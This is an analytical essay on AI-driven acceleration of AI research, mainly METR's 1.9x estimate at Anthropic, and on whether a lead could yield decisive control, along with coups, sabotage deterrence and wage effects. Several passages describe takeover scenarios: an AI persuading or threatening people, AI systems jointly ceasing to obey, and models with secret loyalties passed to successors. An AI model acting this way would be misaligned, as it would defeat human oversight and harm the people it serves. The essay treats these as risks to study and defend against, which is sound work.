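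Salvaggio uses this experiment to argue that benchmark gains are a poor guide to whether AI can improve itself. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning that rewards a model when a computer can confirm its answer is right. He accepts that the resulting gains in mathematics and programming are real, but sees no reason to infer equal gains in choosing hypotheses or knowing when to start again.

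Salvaggio is right that METR's 1.9 doesn't measure those abilities. But much of AI research is checkable work, such as making a training program run faster, so a model can speed up research considerably without good judgement. Salvaggio's evidence is stronger against a prediction he attributes to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that AI will match the best human AI researchers within months.

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush for METR, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. New proofs and newly found software flaws are real results that outsiders can count without a company's permission. However, a capable model would produce a surge of discoveries even if its successor arrived no sooner than usual. The record for algorithms bears most directly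 on self-improvement, but it leaves out whatever AI companies keep secret.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

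Anthropic's public statements moved towards that threshold over the autumn:

| Date | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| August | In its risk report, AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | In the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, an acceleration of at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | In the filing for its share sale, it "may imminently meet" the threshold |

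The August statement sounds firmer than Anthropic was in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version of the risk report gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the acceleration might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

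A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Cotra goes further and concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

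That depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution would bring the pace to only about 1.7 times the old one. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half once one counts the additional research compute separately, the figure would be less than 1.5. The comparison rate also matters, because the policy refers to the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained, and METR suspects that the years it used for comparison may have been slow. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if AI only has to be the main cause of a rough doubling, but much less secure if AI has to account for the whole doubling.

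McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

### Faster than the forecasts

Several people who had thought carefully about this had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR explained that ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress comes from adding compute, so doubling the overall pace would require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

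Mowshowitz puts Anthropic several months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. This comparison needs care because the story's multipliers apply only to algorithms. If Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, as Cotra estimates, its speed-up in October 2026 falls between those of the fictional Agent-1 and Agent-2. In the story, Agent-2 is at work by early 2027. METR's estimate is also evidence against the smaller speed-up from partly automated research that Kokotajlo and his co-authors assumed in their December 2025 revision.

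### From a doubling to superintelligence

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up, which she compares to each of Anthropic's researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She prefers this comparison to each researcher leading a team of ten, because ten people never get ten times as much done as one. At that speed, a researcher does a year's work in about a month. A better model should shorten that time further, which brings the next model sooner. If you naively extrapolate this process, you get superintelligence within a year.

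The extrapolation holds only if the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, each new model speeds up researchers enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems, and there is no serious shortage of chips or data. METR found no serious bottleneck for the coming year, but its view changed several times during the assessment, and it said it wasn't confident in its conclusion.

Other extrapolations give later dates, partly because they are for less extreme outcomes. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads and found late 2027 a plausible date for nearly full automation. The share can't keep multiplying as it did between February and August, because it would soon pass 100 per cent, and people may keep doing the hardest-to-automate work the longest. Patel, in Salvaggio's account, expects AI to match the best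 human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier, so he allows up to several years between AI that is expert at AI research and AI that is expert at everything.

The main difficulty for Cotra's extrapolation is that METR measured only one change of pace. Predicting the next year requires knowing how the pace will change, and very different answers fit that measurement. In these invented cases, progress starts at twice the old rate, and the rate then changes in steps.

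| What happens to the pace | Pace at the end of the year | Years of old-style progress made in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to 1.5 halfway through | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubles every six months | 4 | 3 |
| Doubles every four months | 8 | 4.7 |
| Doubles every two months | 64 | 21 |

A single improvement in how a company works could produce the second row. If every researcher gets a capable assistant, the pace rises and can then stay at the higher level. Cotra's point that AI has to help more and more just to maintain a faster pace is a good reply. If the doubling has lasted for most of a year, AI's contribution has probably been growing, but perhaps only enough to hold the pace steady. Anthropic was also still adding staff and chips, so the doubling doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself.

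The futurist Ramez Naam argued against a runaway in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and he suspects that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. His estimate is more pessimistic than those based on Cunningham and colleagues' model. In that model, the loop would need to be less than twice as strong to raise the gain from 9 to 15 per cent per index point, and about four times as strong to raise it from 4 to 15 per cent.

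Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's data on unreleased models have since weakened that argument. His estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, because a company that keeps buying chips can double its pace even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam said that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, that he might do the same, and that better data were needed.

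## Whether a lead in AI could become control over others

Even if Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, its rivals may be speeding up too, so we can't tell from METR's finding how far ahead any one company could get. A company with a large lead would still have to turn better models into weapons, money or influence before it could make anyone obey it.

### How long leads have lasted

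OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at just over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks.

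That count is by model, though, so a model's lead ends even when the better model comes from the same company. A company whose models held three seven-week leads in a row would stay in front for almost five months.

The developers trailing the leaders in AI have stayed fairly close. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

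These gaps may be underestimates, because a follower that tunes its models to well-known tests looks closer to the leader than it is. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. METR saw several at Anthropic, and other companies presumably have their own, so the true leads could be longer or shorter than the published ones.

### How rivals catch up

A company can learn from a rival's papers, or just from seeing that something works. If it has access to the rival's model, it can collect answers to millions of questions and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Researchers who change jobs know which experiments failed, so their new employer can avoid repeating them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A finished model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them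 gets the result of the training run without paying for it.

The leader can make copying harder by keeping its best models and methods to itself, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use. But it then gives up revenue from its best product, and Hanson argued that a project that isolates itself also stops learning from everyone else.

Chips are much harder to copy than ideas. If two companies have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many AI researchers and train a much larger successor. The other company can order more chips, but only a few factories make the advanced ones, and American export rules limit what Chinese companies may buy. A stolen model also goes out of date. If its owner trains a better one every two months, the thief has to keep stealing or learn to train its own.

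Anthropic took a middle course between selling Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws by itself, and keeping it secret. Before the public release, it let partners in a programme called Project Glasswing use the model to find and fix bugs. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, which Epoch AI puts at more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic used its lead to help others defend themselves, but a less scrupulous company with the same lead could have kept the flaws secret and used them for attacks.

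### A four-month lag at higher speeds

The leading models have gained about 15 index points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that, according to Epoch AI. If progress sped up and rivals stayed four months behind, the gap in points would grow in proportion to the rate of progress. The table also converts each gap into training compute, using the rough rule from Cunningham and colleagues that one point goes with 15 per cent more compute.

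| Pace of progress | Points a year | Gap after a four-month lag | Extra training compute usually associated with that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since April 2024 | 15 | 5 points | 2 times as much |
| 1.9 times the trend | 28.5 | 9.5 points | about 4 times as much |
| Ten times the trend | 150 | 50 points | about 1,100 times as much |

METR's figure of 1.9 is for Anthropic, and applying it to all the leading companies is only an illustration. The actual gap between closed and open models has averaged 8 points in 2026, more than the 5 in the first row, perhaps because the leaders advance in jumps. Fifty points is about three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

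If the leader sped up and its rival did not, the lag between them would grow. Suppose the leader gains 28.5 points a year while a rival that starts 5 points behind continues to gain 15. After a year the gap is 18.5 points, and the rival needs nearly 15 months to reach the leader's current level.

An index point, however, has no fixed value in money, territory or military strength. A chess rating predicts who will win, but nobody knows how many index points would make one army a clear favourite against another. That would depend on how many copies of its AI each side could run, what equipment those copies controlled and how well the enemy had prepared. A one-point lead might be decisive if it let one side break into the other's command network, while a 50-point lead might matter little in an artillery war where neither side could make shells fast enough.

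### Can a soft takeoff produce a winner?

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could dominate all its rivals, but it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a gradual takeoff could also produce such an advantage, which people usually associate with a hard takeoff. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times as fast. On that assumption, he gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would be able to take over.

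Kokotajlo began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and aircraft improved just as dramatically in the twentieth century. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. No state ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, so the great powers kept one another in check. But if progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead might give the same advantage as a 30-year one, and if it were 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months might. Leads of that length are common in technology.

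Kokotajlo then asked whether a project could keep such a lead. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from a single company. He saw no reason for leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because the same kinds of people would be working in the same kinds of offices. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. The leader also wouldn't need to sell its secrets if investors or a parent company would cover its losses, as Google's parent was then doing for DeepMind.

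One of his figures doesn't follow from the others. In his main scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. But he assumes that progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, so six months should equal 5 to 50 years. The lower half of that range is less than the 30 years his historical argument requires.

Kokotajlo himself found a bigger mistake and withdrew the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two projects keep all their discoveries secret and improve in the same way, the one in front gains more and more ideas that the other lacks, but the second still reaches each stage the same number of months later. He compared them to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway one after the other, so that the distance between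 them grows while the delay stays the same.

The delay shrinks if most discoveries are public. Suppose the leader has 30 private ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a month, so the rival is three months behind. Later, thanks mainly to public research, the rival gains 100 ideas a month, while the leader has 40 private ideas. The leader is now further ahead in ideas, but its rival could make up the difference in 12 days.

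Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely a takeoff spreads, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But he still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably win. A commenter pointed out that secrets might accumulate faster than before if research sped up and spying did not. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure this would be enough.

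Whether a lead matters depends on how long it takes to use. A 12-day lead in designing weapons is almost useless if the weapons take two years to build, but it could be enough if an attack needs only software and a few hours.

### From a better design to control

Even a successful attack doesn't by itself give the attacker control of a country. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and have effective control over major matters such as taxes and territory. A decisive strategic advantage makes this possible, but its holder would still have to build and maintain that control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't come close to ruling the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had little wish to use them against every country that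 disobeyed.

The best argument that AI would be different is that it could produce a stream of new weapons rather than just one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and use new weapons faster than anyone could respond. They mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and think such a state might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

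Missile defence shows how much of the work of turning a lead in AI into control over others would take place outside a computer. Suppose AI cut the time needed to design a new interceptor from five years to one month. The state would still have to test it, build a factory and make thousands of copies, which together might take three years. Rivals could watch much of this work by satellite, which would give them time to build more missiles or attack first. The defence would also have to be almost perfect, because even if it stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads, ten would get through.

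An AI that was very good at trading or running businesses could become rich quickly, because it wouldn't need to build new factories. But wealth gives power only while banks, courts and sellers respect the owner's claim to it, and a government that felt threatened could freeze the accounts.

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because the attacker uses machines that other people have already built. They can do enormous damage quickly, but damage alone doesn't give the attacker control. Someone who switches off a country's electricity can't use the blackout to collect its taxes or direct its police. The quickest way to gain control is therefore probably through existing governments and armies, whose members already know how to make people obey.

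### Who would be in control?

A state already has an army, a tax system and land to build on. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a company that used AI to become so good at lobbying and political campaigning that it took over the American government, rather than one that went to war with it.

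An AI acting for itself would start in a weaker position. It would need chips, electricity, and people or robots to keep both going. Yudkowsky's tiny factories built from proteins would let it escape this dependence, if anything like them is possible. Otherwise the AI would have to work through people, by paying, persuading or threatening them, or wait until they had put AI in charge of enough equipment. In his review, Kokotajlo also described a revolution in which many powerful systems in different jobs decide together to stop obeying people. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than human plotters because they would tend to reason alike, but they would also be more likely to share a weakness that people could find and fix.

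The third possibility is that a few people use AI to seize power in their own country. Taking a country by force has always required help from many others, who could refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this protection.

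The most direct way for a head of government or a general to turn a lead in AI into control over others would be to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, until nobody was left whose refusal mattered.

AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could train models to appear to serve every customer while serving him. An army might buy robots that passed all its security tests and then took part in a coup. If such models helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and fewer and fewer people would be able to notice.

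Finally, a few people inside a company or government might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than everyone else at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. Only this route depends on a lead, and the lead needn't be large enough to defeat another great power. The plotters would only have to outmanoeuvre the courts, ministries and rival politicians of one country, and these opponents might be using the previous year's models. If the coup succeeded, the plotters would also control that country's army.

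Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies train their models to refuse to help with coups, enforce rules against misuse by their own staff, and audit models for secret loyalties. They also want companies to share their most advanced systems with several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. They recommend that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

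The advice to use several suppliers is the easiest to follow, and it would help even if nobody could detect a secret loyalty, since the plotters would have to corrupt every supplier's models. It would help much less if the suppliers had all trained their models with the same AI. Refusals are harder to get right, because a model that must refuse unlawful orders will sometimes have to decide which of two rival presidents is lawful. Sharing the best systems reduces the danger from insiders but gives spies more places to steal them from. That added risk seems acceptable if the outside groups work on the company's own secure computers and can't take copies.

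Embedded evaluators could help, because a conspiracy inside a company is harder to organise with outsiders in the building. But they'd have to look for abuse by the company's managers as well as dangerous behaviour by its models. A government planning to misuse AI could also order the evaluators out.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seemed about to give the rival permanent dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

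A state might start the sabotage by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to overt cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort. The saboteur tries to stop the dangerous project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter states from starting such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would work for now because large data centres are hard to put underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

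They want states to make the warnings clear in advance. Their main red line is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. States would tell one another how they would respond as a project approached that line, and would agree on ways to verify one another's activities, such as inspecting data centres and tracking the location of chips.

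The proposal has attracted a lot of criticism. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford disputes the comparison to nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that one country could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a gap of months into a huge one. The earlier calculation supports their claim about the gap in points if research ran at ten times its present pace, but it gives no reason to think that the gap would win a war.

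Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued that a country threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI project and hope to avoid sabotage, since giving up would also mean losing the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country determined to race would still have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. That would gain time, but it would be less useful than preventing the race.

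It is also hard to tell when a rival has crossed the red line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. METR's experience supports him, since it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still wasn't sure how much faster research was going or why. A foreign government deciding whether to attack would have much worse information, unless its spies were very good.

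Even perfect information might not be enough, because progress can speed up greatly without research becoming fully autonomous, as it has at Anthropic. A company could keep a few researchers nominally in charge for years and truthfully say that its research wasn't fully autonomous. Hendrycks and Khoja note that deterrence often works with vague limits, and that nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. But a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country is obviously extreme, while a company hiring fewer researchers than it did last year is not.

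MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sets out two conditions for such a regime to work. There must be some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and interrupting it must prevent smarter-than-human AI. Better algorithms make both conditions harder to meet. As the computing power needed for a given ability falls, a project can use smaller and less conspicuous data centres, and bombing one of them achieves less.

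Good security creates another difficulty because the measures that keep criminals and spies from stealing AI companies' models also protect the companies from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert interference, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja would limit protective measures that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. An American company could reasonably object that its government was asking it to leave its models easy to steal.

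Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply to several of these complaints by arguing that a race would be dangerous even if nobody had invented MAIM. States already spy on one another's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, so it would be safer for them to discuss the limits openly. This is a good case for communication and inspections, but a much weaker one for relying on threats to bomb data centres, since a frightened government could mistake an ordinary training run for the start of a takeover.

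### Nationalisation, resilience and talks

A government worried about a company's lead could take the company over. This would put its models under military security and prevent its executives from using them against the state. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that governments might nationalise several leading projects as innovation sped up. But if a government merged the leading companies into one national project, its head would have the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about, within a state that already controls an army. Nationalisation is safer if legislators, courts and outside auditors can see what the project is doing, though security officials will usually want fewer people to know.

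Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they think China would treat it as a bid for dominance and try to stop it. The original Manhattan Project was a race against a wartime enemy that never got close to a bomb, and it was much easier to keep secret than a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

Other proposals try to make a rival's lead less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against AI-assisted military attacks. They recommend neither winning the race nor slowing it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, along with mutual restraint and reassurance, to threats of preventive war. Such measures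 make sense if a lead grows over years, because countries have time to prepare for each new kind of attack. If one country made ten years of progress in one year, its rivals might be preparing for weapons it had already replaced, but they would still benefit from power stations and command systems that could survive an unforeseen attack.

The United States and China could also be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race to superintelligence. *AI 2040*, a policy plan Kokotajlo wrote with many co-authors, imagines this approach. He discussed it with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, when he presented the plan.

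The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold further talks, in addition to their hotline for AI incidents. If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the hotline could let the White House explain before Beijing retaliated. But the explanation would be believable only if China had some way to check it. A hotline also doesn't let either side inspect the other's training runs, so it does little to show whether one of them is about to move far ahead.

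### Is one ruler better than many?

Bostrom saw strong reasons to want a singleton, a world order with one authority at the top, provided it was a good one. It could end arms races, including the race to build superintelligence. It could also stop a state or a small elite from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources. If people created the authority before anyone had such a lead, they could agree on a fairer division of those resources.

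A singleton needn't be a dictatorship or even look like a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A superintelligent machine could also keep the peace in the background while people ran their own affairs and hardly noticed it. This breadth makes the concept useful, but it also makes it easy to defend singletons in general by describing a pleasant one. A company or an army that won an AI race would be a singleton whose rulers had gained power by outpacing or defeating everyone who might have limited it.

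Bostrom acknowledged that a bad singleton would lack the checks that exist when a single country becomes a tyranny today. People can sometimes leave such a country, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and its citizens can see that others live better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and although even the worst dictators so far have died, it might last for ever with good enough surveillance.

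Bostrom nevertheless thought in 2005 that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He cited the long growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international organisations. The past century fits this pattern less well. Large empires broke up, which partly explains why the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. AI could reverse the trend by making surveillance cheap, although Bostrom noted that cryptography might make central control harder.

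States could get some of the benefits without going that far. An international agency might have the power only to inspect large data centres and shut down forbidden training runs. Its members would keep their armies, taxes and laws, so it wouldn't be a singleton, and a country that found the agency corrupt could still leave. But a great power could also leave in order to race, and the other members would then have to persuade it to come back or threaten the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

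## Politics and economics without a hard takeoff

Suppose AI improves quickly but nobody gets far enough ahead to rule. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and firms, governments, charities and criminals all rent them. Rivals copy most useful inventions within months. A company that treats its customers badly loses some of them, and a state that threatens its neighbours faces neighbours that also have AI. We should expect roughly this world if the feedback loop inside AI companies stays too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that it is too weak now, and add that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI even if the loop grew stronger.

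Two users can rent the same model and still be unequal. A shopkeeper may be able to afford one copy for an hour a day, while an investment bank runs 100,000 copies around the clock. Competition stops any one user from dominating, but the world would still be unsafe, because competition also punishes a firm or an army that slows down so that people can check what its AI does. For most people, the outcome would depend on whether anyone still needed their work and, if nobody did, on what they owned.

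### How AI can raise wages and then cap them

AI can raise a worker's pay while part of the job still requires a person. Once AI can do the whole job, its cost limits what the person can earn. For example, a hypothetical law firm could use AI to read contracts for $5 each, but at first only a person could check the results.

| Stage | Contracts an hour | Price of each review | Cost of AI reading | Most the firm would pay for the person's hour |
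|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person works alone | 1 | $40 | – | $40 |
| AI reads and the person checks | 3 | $30 | $15 | $75 |
| AI can also check, for $6 a contract | 3 | $30 | $15 | $18 |
| The cost of AI checking falls to $2 | 3 | $30 | $15 | $6 |

In the third row, a machine can do an hour's worth of the person's checking for $18, so the firm won't pay her more than that, however much its customers pay. The rise in the second row isn't guaranteed either. If so many firms used AI that the price of a review dropped to $15, her hour would be worth only $30, less than before she had any help.

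The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the world's supply of compute will keep growing. (For physical work, he counts the energy that robots need as part of the compute.)

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. He calls other work supplementary because the economy can grow indefinitely even if the amount of that work stays fixed. As examples, he suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

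In his model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one such task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and using computers for it would soon become profitable. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because people do it for less than a machine would cost.

Wages don't fall to zero, because compute is also scarce. An hour of human work frees some computers to do something else, and the worker can earn up to the value of what those computers then produce. But output keeps growing with the supply of compute while wages don't, so labour's share of income approaches zero in the long run. If output grew tenfold while total wages rose by half, for example, that share would drop from 60 per cent to 9 per cent.

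This end point seems some way off on Restrepo's own figures. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, total compute would have to grow about 80,000-fold on the lower estimate for a brain and 8 million-fold on the higher one. But AI may need far less compute than a brain for many jobs, so wages in those jobs could reach the ceiling much sooner.

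Total wages in the model never fall below what they were before AI. Restrepo proves this by imagining that some workers move to a zone without AI and produce things the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a group at least that much to stay. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI companies want to buy. Restrepo acknowledges this but points out that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, though that would do little for people who own no land.

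Individual workers can also lose even if the total rises. When compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. When compute is plentiful but a better algorithm is still needed, AI can take over a whole task at once. Workers whose skill is the last one AI lacks earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as the algorithm works.

Restrepo also lets AI do science, which speeds up growth. In his formula, the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of compute times (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 per cent a year. Growth doesn't explode because he takes the growth of compute as given and leaves out the loop in which revenue buys more chips.

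Two later papers dispute his end point. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes physical work more expensive to automate than mental work, following the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that a toddler's movements are harder for machines than chess. Labour's share can then stay above zero however much compute there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies verification as the lasting bottleneck, because somebody has to decide what is wanted, check that the AI did it and accept liability if it didn't. In the contract example, that would keep the firm in the second row. Either bottleneck could protect wages for years. The protection would be permanent only if robots stayed expensive or machines remained bad at checking one another, and companies have strong incentives to work on both problems.

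### Has AI started to replace workers?

Studies of employment disagree about whether this has begun. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it could do, and adjusted for how well each firm was doing overall. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

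In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, but their earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1 per cent.

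Both results could be right, because a firm's decision not to hire a graduate has little effect on the pay of people who already work there. Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 could also explain the American finding. Comparing workers within the same firm partly accounts for these factors, but a firm short of money may cut junior programmers first. The data in both studies also end before the coding agents of 2026.

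### Who would own the machines?

If income moves from wages to machines, it goes to the machines' owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as people accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove this check on inequality.

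Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which don't become more productive when AI improves, and 42 per cent of Americans own no shares at all. So they suggest an income Gini of around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

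The gap could then keep widening, because large investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, bringing modern equipment to workers who have too little of it. Minerals and land wouldn't make up for this, since natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income.

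Trammell and Patel conclude that almost nothing except a steeply progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that the tax would have to be global, since a factory that needs no workers can be built nearly anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, leaves existing capital in place but puts all new investment in the other. At a 5 per cent annual return, the other country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax in about a decade. At a 100 per cent return, this takes less than a year.

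Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share would reach zero only under extreme conditions. This could happen if capital grew without limit, but that requires returns to always exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's is better. If it loses 30 per cent a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year no matter how many already exist. Otherwise people stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

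Albrecht is probably right that labour's share of income is unlikely to fall to zero, but the alternative he describes would still be a dramatic change. Capital's share in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. If it doubled, most of what worries Trammell and Patel would follow, even though people would still earn something from work.

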